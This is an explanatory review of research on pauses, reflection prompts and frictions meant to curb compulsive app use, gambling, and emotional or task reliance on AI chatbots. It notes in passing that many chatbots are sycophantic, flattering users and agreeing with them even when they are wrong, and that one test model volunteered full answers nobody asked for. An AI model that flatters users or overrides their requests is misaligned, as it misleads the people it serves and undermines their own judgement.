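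The 187 smokers each did one of six short tasks. Those who imagined throwing the cigarette away rated their craving 4.24 points lower afterwards on a scale from 0 to 100. Craving rose slightly among smokers who only looked at the picture, and the difference between the two groups was barely statistically significant. Smokers who also made a throwing movement with their arm showed no reliable reduction in craving.

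This is weak evidence. Each group had about 30 people, and the researchers acknowledge that the result would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons they made. A fall of four points might be enough to get an undecided smoker through a brief urge, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone smoked less.

In detached mindfulness, a technique from a form of psychotherapy called metacognitive therapy, a person notices a thought, recognises it as a passing event in the mind, and lets it go without analysing or fighting it. For example, she may picture her thoughts as clouds or as trains passing through a station. The technique conflicts with Kross and Ayduk's approach, in which people gain distance in order to analyse the experience.

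*Detached mindfulness as a stand-alone intervention* (Myers and Solem, 2026) reviews 14 studies, including a German trial that tested the technique in daily life. In the trial, 100 people prone to repetitive negative thinking listened to a recording of about four and a half minutes three times a day for five days. Half pictured their thoughts as clouds, leaves or trains, while the other half heard a similar recording that never mentioned their thoughts. Both groups had fewer repetitive thoughts and felt better, and the review lists no advantage for detached mindfulness.

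Without the second recording, the trial would have seemed to show that detached mindfulness worked, when the improvement may have come from resting, being distracted or expecting to feel better. A reminder on a chatbot app could work in the same way, in which case a pleasant picture of clouds might help as much as a question that prompts reflection. Myers and Solem also found very large improvements in three small clinical trials, but these figures compare patients before and after treatment, so they include any recovery that would have happened without it.

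Longer training in mindfulness may reduce cravings more, although the evidence is poor. *Mindfulness interventions for craving reduction in substance use disorders and behavioral addictions* (Demina, Petit and colleagues, 2023) combined 17 trials with 1,228 participants and estimated a fairly large reduction (effect size 0.70). However, the reviewers declined to conclude that the effect was really that large, because results varied widely between trials and most trials had serious weaknesses. Most courses lasted weeks and included regular sessions with an instructor. Only one trial, with 30 participants, concerned a behaviour (online gaming) instead of a substance.

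### When the urge is for company

None of these studies involved chatbots, and the drinking studies differ from the case of an AI companion because a student who turns down a beer at a party still has her friends around her, while Anna gives up company along with the habit when she closes the app at midnight. An equally strong reminder would probably work less often for her, and she would lose more when it did.

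The cloud exercise also suits loneliness less well than nicotine cravings. A smoker loses nothing of value if she lets the urge pass. Anna's wish to talk to someone may be a sign that she needs to, so treating it as a passing thought could be a mistake. For users who regard the chatbot as a partner, imagining throwing it away might feel like a break-up. Nobody has tested this, but it is a reason not to copy the smoking exercise directly.

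Perspective-taking looks more promising for emotional reliance because it brings a real person to mind. If Anna asks herself how her friend Maria would spend the evening, she may realise she could ring Maria. But the technique depended on having a suitable friend to imagine, and all the students in the drinking studies belonged to sports teams, arts groups or other campus societies. The most isolated users may have no such friend, and the question could remind them of that.

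The results apply best to people who open a chatbot mainly out of habit, such as the man who uses a role-play app in bed. His situation is fairly close to that of a student who drinks because it is Friday. The reminders led students to drink less often, but not to drink less each time. If his use followed the same pattern, he would open the app on somewhat fewer nights, but when he did open it, he would still be awake at three in the morning.

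## Pauses before opening apps and messages during gambling

The drinking reminders arrived at fixed hours, whether or not a student had a drink within reach, but software can interrupt people at the moment they act on an urge. Researchers have tested such interruptions mainly in phone apps and online gambling. A few studies also compared a reflective message with a pause without a message.

### The one sec app

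People install the phone app one sec to cut down on other apps. They choose which apps it applies to, most often Instagram. When they tap one of these, one sec shows a message, makes them wait a few seconds, and then lets them continue or turn back.

Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, followed 280 users for six weeks. On average, users abandoned 36% of their attempts to open an app guarded by one sec. By the end, they tried to open these apps 37% less often than in the first week. Someone who tapped on Instagram 20 times a day in the first week would tap on it about 13 times a day by the sixth and abandon four or five of those attempts, so it would open about eight times. That is 60% below the original 20 taps, close to the reported 57% fall in openings. Users also said they spent less time on the apps and were more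 satisfied with their use.

The field study compared users only with themselves, so it can't show how much of the fall was due to one sec. People may install such an app when their phone use is at its worst, and some would then have cut down anyway. The users had also all chosen to install it, so the result may not apply to people who don't want to use their phones less. Two of the researchers have a stake in the app, since Riedel developed it and one sec's website lists Grüning as its lead scientist.

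### What the message adds

Grüning and colleagues also tested the app's three features separately in a preregistered online experiment with 500 people. They measured how often people watched viral clips from social media. An explicit option to back out reduced viewing the most. The wait reduced it too, but the message encouraging people to deliberate did not.

This result is discouraging for reflection prompts, because the message was the only part of the intervention that explicitly prompted reflection. But people may also reflect without being told to. An option to back out turns an automatic tap into a choice, and a wait gives people time to reconsider. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against adding a reflective message to a pause than against reflection itself. The setting was also artificial, and participants had less reason to examine their viewing than someone who has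 been trying to quit Instagram for months.

### Questions, plans and waits compared

*Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) reports a test of the one sec app in the daily lives of 269 teenagers aged 13 to 17. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority, working with Grüning and Riedel, recorded the teenagers' social media use for two weeks, then randomly assigned them to one of three versions of the app for four weeks.

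In the reflection group, every fifth attempt to open a social media app brought up two questions, "Why do you want to access [the app] right now?" and "How are you feeling right now?" Participants answered by tapping one of 13 reasons and one of 12 emotions. The planning group had to set a time limit of up to 45 minutes each time they opened an app. When the time ran out, they could either leave the app or do a small task, such as tracing a pattern on the screen, and set a new limit. The waiting group had to sit through a six-second animation telling them to take a deep breath each time they opened an app, then confirm that they still wanted to use it. All three groups could choose at the prompt not to continue to the app.

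| Outcome | Reflection | Planning | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in daily time on social media | −7% (not significant) | −31% | −36% |
| Change in number of sessions per day | −11% | −38% | −59% |
| Change in average session length | No significant change | +27% | +40% |
| Share of prompts at which participants turned back | 14% | 23% | 28% |

The reduction in the waiting group would be about 65 minutes for someone who spends three hours a day on social media. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, an academic paper on the same experiment, reports slightly larger reductions for planning and waiting, and also finds no significant change from reflection.

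The reflection questions appeared only a fifth as often as the other prompts, which the Danish authority thinks probably explains their weak effect. If participants saw a question at one opening in five and turned back at 14% of them, the questions directly prevented only about 3% of openings. The share of prompts at which people turned back is a fairer comparison, and by that measure a question was still only half as effective as a wait. Asking at every opening might have reduced use more, but it might also have taught the teenagers to tap any answer to get past the screen.

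Planning is arguably a reflection prompt too, since it asks people to think about their use before going on. But it asks what they are about to do, while the reflection questions ask why they want to do it or how they feel. Some earlier work also favours questions about plans. In a two-week study with 28 participants, described in SciLogs' *How to stop overusing your phone*, an app called MindPhone asked people each time they unlocked their phones either why they wanted to use the phone or what they wanted to do afterwards. The question about what came afterwards significantly reduced phone use, according to *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* (Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues, 2024). The paper also cites a study in which people who had to state why they were opening Facebook, and were later reminded of their answer, seemed to visit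 less often and spend less time there.

A companion app may therefore do better to ask "What will you do after this chat?" than "How are you feeling?" The evidence is thin, because the MindPhone study was small and the Danish planning group also had a time limit, a reminder and a task to do if they wanted more time, so these results don't isolate the effect of the question itself.

The longer sessions in the planning and waiting groups have at least two possible explanations. Participants may have given up quick checks, leaving only the visits that were already long, or they may have stayed longer because opening the app took more effort. Total time fell by about a third either way, but a prompt that only delays entry doesn't help someone who has trouble stopping once they are in the app.

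The Danish results suggest that a prompt that adds some friction can still help people who have less control over their habit. In the planning group, participants with high scores for social media addiction cut their use by 38%, compared with 23% for those with low scores. In the waiting group, addiction scores made no significant difference. The high scorers were schoolchildren, not patients in treatment, so the finding may not extend to people with a severe compulsion.

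Despite the reduction in use, participants' well-being, sense of social connection, satisfaction with social media and fear of missing out did not change significantly in any group. Only the waiting group felt they overused social media slightly less. In the planning and waiting groups, the time between the last use in the evening and the first use the next morning grew by about 15 minutes, which participants may have spent sleeping.

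The trial had no group without prompts, so changes over time, such as school holidays or the novelty of being in a study, could have affected the figures for each group. But these changes should have affected all three groups similarly, so they can't easily explain why planning and waiting did so much better than reflection.

### Effects over months

Haliburton and colleagues analysed an average of 13.4 weeks of past records from 1,039 people who already used the app one sec. Attempts to open the guarded apps fell steeply at first and then levelled off. Users turned back on 33% of attempts over the whole period, but this share also declined over time.

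The second trend could mean that the pause was losing its effect. One user said that after a couple of months the wait was just something they had to do to get into Instagram. But it could also mean that the pause had already changed users' habits. Someone who no longer opens Instagram when bored will mostly open it for a purpose, and then has no reason to turn back. Several users described this change. Each explanation may be true of different people, and the falling number of attempts suggests that the second explanation applies to many of them.

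The researchers recruited participants through a banner in the one sec app, so the study missed anyone who had deleted it. People who found the pause useless or annoying were probably more likely to delete the app, which would make the long-term results look better than they were. Even among those who stayed, 27% had at least one gap of two days or more in their records, which the researchers treated as a break from the pauses. Attempts to open the guarded apps rose just before a break and were high when users returned, but fell again within hours of the pauses resuming. This suggests that some users still need the pause and have not formed a lasting new habit.

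Milder prompts may wear off sooner. *Active nudging towards digital well-being* tested built-in iPhone prompts that added little friction and were easy to switch off, and people's old patterns of use gradually began to return after a few days. In the Danish experiment, participants turned back most often on the first day and somewhat less often after that, but the reduction in their total use lasted for all four weeks. Researchers therefore couldn't conclude that a chatbot prompt had stopped working just because people turned back less often. They would also need to measure total use of the chatbot.

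### Messages during gambling

Gambling operators have long used pop-up messages that interrupt play. In New Zealand, the law requires gambling machines to show one at least every 30 minutes of continuous play. Some messages are informative, such as "Play only with the money you can lose". Others are reflection prompts, which encourage self-appraisal, such as "Have you spent more money than you intended?" Gambling research is useful here because it compares the two kinds, and because a gambler, like someone deep in a conversation with an AI companion, is already absorbed when the message appears.

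*The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues, 2021) pooled 18 studies and found medium average effects of 0.505 on behaviour and 0.413 on cognition, in a unit very similar to Cohen's d. But the plausible range for the effect on behaviour was about 0.26 to 0.75, and results varied a great deal between studies. Neither the setting nor whether participants were gamblers explained the variation.

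The pooled figures don't show that self-appraisal works. Bjørseth and colleagues pooled it with informative messages and reminders of limits that players had set. The behavioural measures ranged from the number of bets to whether players kept to a limit, and the cognitive measures included simply remembering the message. They also included some studies without a comparison group, and they describe the effects as short-term.

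Studies that look at self-appraisal separately give it modest support. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* (Harris and Griffiths, 2016) describes two experiments with a total of 251 regular players of gambling machines. Self-appraisal messages affected players' self-reported thoughts and behaviour more than informative messages did, both during the session and when they next played. A smaller experiment, with 30 gamblers, measured the betting itself. Self-appraisal messages slowed the pace of betting only when players were losing, and had no effect on how much they bet.

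A French trial, *Impact of Warning Pop-Up Messages on the Gambling Behavior, Craving, and Cognitions* (Caillon, Grall-Bronnec and colleagues, 2021), came closer to real gambling. Regular online gamblers played on their favourite site in a hospital laboratory, using their own accounts and money. The researchers randomly assigned them to see four informative, four self-appraisal or four blank pop-ups, which appeared between bets and stayed on the screen until the player closed them. Because the blank pop-ups also interrupted play, any difference between the groups should have come from the words.

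The wording of the messages made little difference. In the analysis of 58 participants, self-appraisal messages reduced the time spent gambling only among people who bet on sport and horses, not among poker players. Two weeks later, the same bettors expected gambling to do more for them, the opposite of what the researchers wanted. Informative messages weakened at-risk gamblers' illusion that they could influence the outcome of a bet. Most participants found the pop-ups disturbing and irritating.

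Only 26 of the participants bet on sport or horses, and they were split across three groups, so chance could easily have produced both the benefit and the harm. The trial also excluded people with the most severe gambling problems, because the researchers considered it unethical to have them gamble for a study. It is therefore weak evidence either way about those who most need help. But the trial, like the one sec experiment, found that the wording adds little to the effect of the interruption.

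A pop-up's effect can look large even when very few people respond to it. Harris and Griffiths describe a study of 800,000 online slot machine sessions on a real gambling site, half from before the site introduced a pop-up telling players they had reached 1,000 spins and half from after. Nine times as many sessions ended at that point after the pop-up was introduced, but fewer than 1% of the players who saw it stopped. People who play 1,000 spins without stopping are also likely to be among the hardest to persuade.

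An interruption can even increase the urge to continue. In an experiment with 141 students playing electronic blackjack, which Harris and Griffiths also review, those given a longer break reported more craving to continue than those given a shorter one. Anna might likewise spend an enforced break from her companion thinking about what she wants to tell it. In a study of 59 students playing virtual slot machines, however, a pop-up reminding players of their spending limit did not raise craving and made them more likely to keep to the limit.

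### TikTok's screen-time prompt

In March 2023, TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit for users under 18, which they could easily bypass when the hour was up. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* describes parts of Kentucky's lawsuit against the company that officials had meant to keep secret. According to the complaint, the time-limit prompts reduced teenagers' average use from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day in a TikTok experiment. That is a 1.4% fall, compared with 36% for the six-second wait in Denmark.

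Kentucky alleges that this was partly intentional. According to the complaint, TikTok judged the feature by measures such as public trust in the platform, rather than by whether teenagers spent less time there, and planned to reconsider the design if it cut their use by more than 10%. TikTok replied that the complaint contained misleading quotations and took outdated documents out of context. The motives are for a court to decide, but the reported effect is useful evidence because few companies publish such results. The case also shows a problem with relying on companies to design these prompts, since a company that earns money from people's attention has a reason to prefer prompts that people can ignore.

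The European Commission made a similar criticism in February 2026, when it preliminarily found that TikTok's time-management tools did not seem effective because they were easy to dismiss and added little friction. *TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law, Commission says* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the Commission also objected to features such as infinite scroll, which keeps supplying new videos. The Commission wants TikTok to change the basic design of its service, including by adding effective breaks at night. As of May 2026, TikTok could still contest the findings, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), and a final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

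### Chosen or imposed, before or during use

TikTok's prompt differed from one sec in several ways. Teenagers had not asked for it, it appeared after an hour of use, and they could dismiss it with little effort. None of these studies varied all three separately, so it is hard to be sure which matters most.

A prompt's effect may last longer when people can choose whether to see it. In *Self-Nudging for Accuracy to Reduce Misinformation Sharing Online*, Stock (2023) tested a question that prompts users to think about accuracy before they share something. Some of the 965 participants could decide whether to see the question, while others saw it regardless. After 24 hours, those who had the choice were still better than a comparison group at sharing true rather than false information, while the benefit of the imposed question had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant. The difference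 between the chosen and imposed versions was only just significant, and sharing false news is not a compulsive habit, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

The pauses worked even though the Danish teenagers did not choose which version they received. But the teenagers had volunteered for a study and installed the app themselves. Prompts designed by someone else may therefore work if people are willing to try them.

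Riley, Oakes and Lawn (2024), in *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, reviewed 55 studies and found that few gamblers chose to use the tools on offer, partly because they thought such tools were for people who already had a problem. In one study of almost 50,000 online gamblers, only 1.31% set a voluntary limit on their deposits, although high-intensity players who set one cut their spending more than those who didn't. In another study, messages encouraging gamblers to set a limit raised the share who did from 0.08% to 0.71%. An optional pause in a chatbot could therefore help the people who switch it on but have almost no effect on average use.

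Prompts before use generally did better than prompts during use, but the Danish planning group was an exception. When people in this group reached a time limit they had set themselves, they ended the session 43.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% when they first opened the app. The task required to continue may have helped, and people who had already spent as long as they planned may have been ready to leave. They reached the limit in only about a tenth of the sessions they began, so most of the reduction in use must have come from something other than stopping at the limit.

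A trial of another app, Wellspent, also supports reminders at limits that people set themselves. In *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App*, researchers randomly assigned 70 iPhone users to the app or to a control group for three weeks. When a session passed the user's own time limit, a full-screen message encouraged them to stop but let them continue. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* reports that people with the app spent less time on their most problematic social media apps. They also scored better on problematic smartphone use overall, but not on problematic social media use or confidence in their own self-control.

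Asking people to set a limit does not always help. Harris and Griffiths describe a laboratory study in which everyone who was asked to set a time limit before gambling did so, and they played for less time than people who were not asked. But Riley and colleagues cite a study of real online gamblers in which similar prompts led more people to set limits without reducing how much they gambled. This may be partly because people set their limits too high. The Danish planning group used, on average, only 27% of the time they had allowed themselves, and most of them never reached their limits.

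For the man who opens a role-play app in bed, the most promising pause would be one he switches on himself. It would ask how long he wants to stay before he starts, and make him do something slightly tiresome to get more time. A dismissible break reminder that the company shows him mid-story would be much closer to TikTok's prompt. Neither would do much to reduce the chatbot's influence on him, since these pauses affect whether he opens the app and how long he stays, not what he thinks of its replies.

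## Prompts that make people think before using an AI's answer

Researchers have also begun to test prompts within chatbot conversations, mostly in schoolwork and short writing tasks. These tests concern task reliance, which is easier to study than emotional reliance because researchers can take the AI away afterwards and see what people can do alone.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes experiments in which people worked on arithmetic or reading comprehension with AI help, then without it. After a session of only 10 to 15 minutes, they did worse on their own and gave up more often than people who had never had the help.

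### The fractions experiment

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this kind of loss while leaving people free to ask the AI for anything. In August 2026, 704 adults in the UK practised fraction arithmetic online, with problems such as (1/2 ÷ 3/5) − 1/9. They did ten exercises, seeing the correct answer after each one, and then took a six-question test without AI. Those who had an assistant during practice knew they would not have it for the test.

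By default, the assistant explained the method or named the next step but left the sums to the user. If the user explicitly asked for the full answer, the assistant gave it straight away. The researchers wanted people to get a full answer only by deliberately asking for one. During development, they had noticed that the underlying model tended to give complete answers that nobody had requested.

Researchers randomly assigned people to five groups. One group practised without AI, and another had an AI assistant with nothing added. The other three had the assistant with feedback, a reward, or both.

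The feedback appeared after each exercise, and an AI model wrote it from the record of the person's chats. It had three short parts:

- **"How you used the assistant"** described what the person had asked for and when.
- **"What that meant for your practice"** explained what they had or had not practised as a result. Someone who asked for a full answer, for example, had practised reading a solution but not producing one.
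- **"Something to notice"** prompted them to reflect, perhaps on whether they could have named the first step themselves.

A bar also showed who had done the work, on a scale from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". People had to confirm that they had reviewed the summary before they could continue. The researchers instructed the model not to praise or blame anyone or suggest using the assistant less, because they feared that people would use it less just to please them. In the results, that would look the same as better judgement.

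In the reward groups, a correct answer earned 10 points if the person had worked alone or asked only for guidance, 5 if they had asked for a partial result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. People in the other groups earned 10 points for any correct answer. The points had no cash value.

| Group | Exercises on which people asked for the full answer | Score on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
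| No AI | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant with reward | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant with both | 10% | 64% |

Maier and colleagues compared all participants who received feedback with all those who had the assistant but no feedback. Feedback lowered the odds of asking for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of getting a test question right (odds ratio 1.51). The reward had no statistically significant effect on either.

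### How large the effects were

People who had only the assistant asked for the full answer on 18% of exercises, compared with 13% for people who had feedback without the reward. The average fall across both feedback groups was five percentage points. The odds ratio of 0.47 would suggest a larger fall, to about 9%, because it lowers the odds from about 0.22 (18 to 82) to about 0.10.

The two figures differ because the odds ratio describes the change for a given person, and people varied widely in how readily they asked. With an odds ratio of 0.47, someone who asks half the time would drop to 32%, but someone who asks 95% of the time would drop only to 90%, and someone who asks 2% of the time would drop to 1%. About 61% of the assistant-only group never asked for a full answer, so most people had little or nothing to cut.

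The fall from 18% to 13% is equivalent to going from about 1.6 full answers per person to 1.2 over nine exercises. Test scores rose by about five percentage points, or a third of a question out of six.

Neither result is secure, because both odds ratios would narrowly miss statistical significance with the more usual two-sided tests. The researchers had predicted the direction of each effect in advance and used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in that direction. A simpler comparison of group averages gives firmer support for the fall in requests, with a range of one to nine percentage points. For test scores, the range is from no gain to a gain of about 11 points.

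Using the assistant without feedback also did little harm. People who practised this way scored three points lower than people without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The feedback group scored about the same as the group without AI, so practising with the assistant and feedback was no better for learning fractions than working alone.

Having to ask for the full answer may already have protected people. Fewer than 40% of the assistant-only group ever asked for it, whereas 61% of participants in one of the earlier experiments on persistence said they had used the AI mainly to get answers. An ordinary chatbot that volunteers full answers may do more harm, so there would be more for feedback to prevent. But the feedback would also have to persuade people to ignore an answer already on the screen.

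### What the feedback and the reward changed

The feedback combined a record of what people had done, a warning about its downsides and a question to think about. It also made them stop and click a button. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effects of these elements. In the one sec experiment, the message encouraging people to deliberate had no effect beyond that of the pause, and the same could be true here. If the warning caused most of the effect, a fixed label might work as well. To find out, researchers would need to give separate groups only the record, only the warning, only the question or a blank screen.

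Feedback seems to have interrupted runs of requests for full answers without preventing the first request. Similar shares of people with feedback (38%) and in the assistant-only group (39%) asked for at least one full answer. After such a request, however, people with feedback asked for another on the next exercise 55.9% of the time, compared with 69.7% for people without feedback. Both groups asked for guidance about equally often.

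It is less clear that people came to understand themselves better. Those who had feedback did not predict their test scores more accurately, and their confidence was no better at indicating which of their answers were right. They may simply have felt watched. The notes were neutral, but a bar labeled "Mostly the assistant" can still feel like criticism, especially when participants can tell that the researchers are interested in how much help they ask for.

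The reward reduced requests for help of any kind (odds ratio 0.39), but people in that group didn't do better on the test, and their average score was the lowest of any group. Their requests for full answers fell by about three percentage points, just short of statistical significance, so the experiment doesn't rule out a modest effect. Real money might also have worked better than points.

Some people in the reward groups seem to have tailored their requests to the scoring rules. One asked for a push in the right direction "so i easily earn 5 points". Another had the assistant calculate separate steps, which counted only as asking for a partial result. So for task reliance, getting people to use a chatbot less may not improve what they can do without it.

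The trainee who has a chatbot draft all her emails might get similar feedback, with a message saying that the chatbot wrote the opening of her last five and asking whether she could start the next one. Maier and colleagues propose something close to this for ordinary assistants. In their example, the assistant tells a student that it has solved five calculus problems of the same type that week and offers practice on the step it has been doing for the student.

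### Six ways to slow down a chatbot

Other designs change the chat itself. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, asked 24 people to write paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power. Each person wrote one paragraph with an ordinary chatbot, one without AI, and one with each of six chatbots that had some added friction:

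- **Long prompt:** Users must write at least 20 words, and the reply is only about half as long as their prompt.
- **Draft first:** Users must write their own tentative answer before the chatbot comments on it and adds to it.
- **Held keys:** The reply is readable only while users hold down four keys at once, which takes both hands.
- **Timed view:** Users move a slider to see the reply for 15 seconds, and they can't copy it.
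- **One sentence:** The chatbot replies with a single sentence each time.
- **Questions only:** The chatbot never gives an answer and only asks questions.

After each paragraph, people rated their workload and how strongly they felt that the writing was their own. At the end of the session, they solved 50 arithmetic problems meant to clear their short-term memory, then tried to reproduce what they had written.

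| Change compared with the ordinary chatbot | Workload | Minutes taken | Sense of ownership (1–5) | Share of text recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long prompt | +5.7 | +3.4 | +1.9 | +23 points |
| Draft first | +2.1 | +2.0 to 2.3 | +1.0 | +7 points (not significant) |
| Held keys | +4.6 | +2.0 to 2.3 | +1.0 | +23 points |
| Timed view | +5.7 | +2.0 to 2.3 | +1.2 | +29 points |
| One sentence | +4.6 | +2.0 to 2.3 | +1.4 | +21 points |
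| Questions only | +5.6 | +3.0 | +2.3 | +40 points |
| No AI | +3.4 | +1.3 | +2.7 | +50 points |

With the ordinary chatbot, people took about three minutes, rated their ownership 2 out of 5 and recalled 38% of what they had written. Every kind of friction made the work harder and slower, but people also felt it was more their own. Only the questions-only and one-sentence versions made people significantly better at picking out their exact sentence from four options.

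The row for writing without AI most weakens the case for friction. People who wrote alone finished faster than with any of the six designs, felt more ownership and remembered more. They also found it less work than every design except drafting first. Someone who only wanted to keep doing her own thinking would have done better without the chatbot. However, the tasks favoured writing alone because they were short and needed no outside facts, and Chen and Gero did not measure the quality of the paragraphs.

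Drafting first is the closest of the six frictions to a reflection prompt because it makes people consider their own view before they see the AI's. It added the least work, and in interviews it was the second most common choice for the friction that gave people the greatest sense of ownership. Yet it barely improved their memory of the text. After people wrote a draft, the chatbot still gave them finished prose to copy. One participant supplied their own points about space exploration, then asked the chatbot to turn them into 50 to 75 words.

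Chen and Gero suggest that contributing an idea at the start may not be enough if the chatbot then does the rest. Similarly, the trainee could decide what she wants to say in an email and still get no practice writing it.

People also found ways round the limits. One person padded prompts with strings of repeated letters to reach 20 words, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. With the timed view, one person asked for text a sentence at a time so it was easier to note down before it disappeared. Some adaptations involved more thought. When the chatbot gave only one sentence, people broke the task into a claim, an explanation and examples, and sent about six messages instead of two.

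The study had only 24 participants, in sessions of about an hour, and it doesn't show whether anyone became a better or worse writer. Remembering a paragraph is a sign of having been involved in writing it, but we would also expect it of people who spent twice as long on the paragraph and wrote more of it themselves.

### Assistants that ask questions, and study modes

The questions-only design did best of the six on ownership and recall, but participants disagreed about it. One participant found the questions gave useful direction. Another had already settled on an argument and wanted facts to support it, but got more questions. Several said they would like to switch between questions and direct help.

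Companies already offer something like this. ChatGPT's study mode, launched in July 2025, guides students through a problem step by step instead of just answering, and Google and Anthropic have similar modes. OpenAI said in *Introducing study mode* that it planned to train this behaviour directly into its main models once it had learned what worked best.

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) gives early results from a randomised study of more than 300 college students. Some prepared for exams with study mode, while others used resources without AI, such as Google Search and YouTube. Students who used study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics (for example, 69 instead of 60). Neuroscience scores did not clearly differ, although technical problems had reduced some students' study time.

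The comparison group had no AI, so the study can't show whether ChatGPT with guiding questions worked better than ordinary ChatGPT would have. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know whether the gains last.

A school trial that Maier and colleagues cite did make that comparison. Students who practised maths with unrestricted ChatGPT did better during practice but worse in the later exam than students without AI. A version with safeguards, which steered students towards working out the answer, prevented the loss but gave them no advantage over students without AI. Feedback had a similar result in the fractions experiment, which suggests that both approaches mainly limit harm.

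Students may also resist assistants that withhold answers. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) analysed 500 conversations and found that students ignored the AI's guidance (49.0%), reworded their requests to avoid it (20.8%) or asked outright for the answer (18.3%). They resisted about as much on platforms with teaching constraints as on an unrestricted one. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) points out that students face almost no social consequences for dodging a chatbot's question, whereas with a human tutor they feel some obligation to try.

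Students given an assistant that asks guiding questions can also turn to another chatbot. *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026) compared four teaching assistants for programming. Among students whose assistant asked guiding questions and knew which problem they were working on, 23% (7 of 30) also used another chatbot, compared with 9–15% in the other groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. Students whose assistant asked guiding questions without knowing the problem sent it about 11 messages per problem, roughly twice as many as any other group. They were probably struggling to get help, so message counts alone would overstate how engaging that assistant was.

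An optional mode avoids some of this resistance, but it has the same weakness as voluntary gambling limits, because the students who switch it on are likely to be those who already want to do the work. Feedback like that in the fractions experiment could reach more people, because they can still get the full answer and so have less reason to leave.

### Whether prompts wear off or become a crutch

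Nearly all of this evidence comes from single sessions. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) argues that prompts that work for an hour could fail over months. People may learn to answer them without thinking, just as they dismiss familiar security warnings. Or they may come to reflect only when the software prompts them to, and lose the habit of checking their own reasoning. A doctor who had used such a system for years might then be worse off without it than if she had never had the prompts.

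Prompts could plausibly become less effective with repetition, but de Jong supports this mainly with research on warnings, which usually repeat the same message. The feedback in the fractions experiment changed with what the person had just done. Maier and colleagues also varied its wording because they expected people to stop reading nine similar notes. They did not report whether the effect weakened from the first note to the last.

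Longer studies of other prompts have had mixed results. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026) followed 31 people for 28 days as they exercised with personalised AI feedback. Their performance held up throughout, but their rate of improvement levelled off after two weeks, and they reported getting used to the feedback. People also improve more slowly as they get fitter, so getting used to the feedback may have had little to do with the levelling off. The Danish phone pauses, by contrast, kept total use down for all four weeks.

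To show that prompts are a crutch that replaces people's own reflection, researchers would have to find that people reflect less once the prompts stop than they would have if they had never seen one. None of these studies tested that. The students in the drinking studies slipped back when the prompts stopped, but they may just have returned to their old habits. A proper test would give one group prompts for several months and another group none, then remove the prompts and compare how both groups used the AI.

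The most direct evidence so far points the other way, but it is weak. *Stop Writing for Me* (Kang, 2026) describes a 14-day study of 29 actors who kept a journal in the voice of their character. For part of the study, they used a tool that gave them three questions a day about the role and would not write anything for them. They found the journal less of a burden with the questions. Once they no longer had the tool, they tended to agree that they remembered its style of question or came up with similar ones themselves (an average of 4.87 on a seven-point scale).

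That is only slightly above the midpoint, and the actors were judging themselves. Remembering a question is also easier than asking it unprompted in the middle of rehearsals. Still, the study shows that people can retain something from the questions, at least for a short time.

*SocraticAI* (Sunil and Thakkar, 2025) reports a similar pattern with a university programming tutor that required students to reflect and limited their daily use. Within two to three weeks, students moved from vague requests for help to breaking problems into parts, and over 75% wrote substantive reflections. But they were also taking a programming course, so they would probably have learned to ask better questions anyway.

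Prompts may also work better for some people than for others. In studies that de Jong reviews, making people form their own judgement before seeing an AI's advice mainly helped those who enjoy thinking hard. People engaged with the exercise when they felt able to solve the problem and otherwise took the AI's suggestion. If this holds generally, the people who most need the practice would benefit least from prompts. Maier and colleagues found no sign that their feedback worked better for people who enjoy thinking or feel confident, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a difference.

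### Why emotional reliance may be different

Someone practising fractions for a test has a reason to want fewer full answers from an AI, and the feedback reminds her of that reason. Anna, however, opens her AI companion because she wants company, and she gets it. A note saying that she had used it on four of the last five evenings would not show her that she was missing her goal, and might just embarrass her.

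Most people in the fractions experiment never asked for a full answer, so they also had no strong urge to resist. Their behavior is weak evidence about people who keep reinstalling an app they have tried to give up.

Emotional reliance also takes longer to develop than these experiments lasted. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that people felt closer to a chatbot and told it more about themselves as the sessions went on, whichever version they used. A prompt that works in the first hour might have much less influence once people feel closer to the chatbot.

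Researchers would also need to measure different outcomes, because a test taken without AI can't show whether Anna has become better at coping. One trial of personal advice, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), ran for 12 sessions over three weeks and measured each week whether people preferred advice from AI or from humans. A study of reflection prompts for companion users would need a similar design, along with a record of how much time the users spent with other people.

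Drafting first might carry over better to the chatbot's influence on personal decisions. Before asking whether to forgive her sister, Anna could write down what she thinks and why, then compare the reply with her own view. But many models tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with and flattering users even when the users are wrong. If Anna shows the chatbot her draft, it may just repeat her opinion in better prose, so she would probably do better to write it somewhere the chatbot can't see.

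## When the chatbot itself leads the reflection

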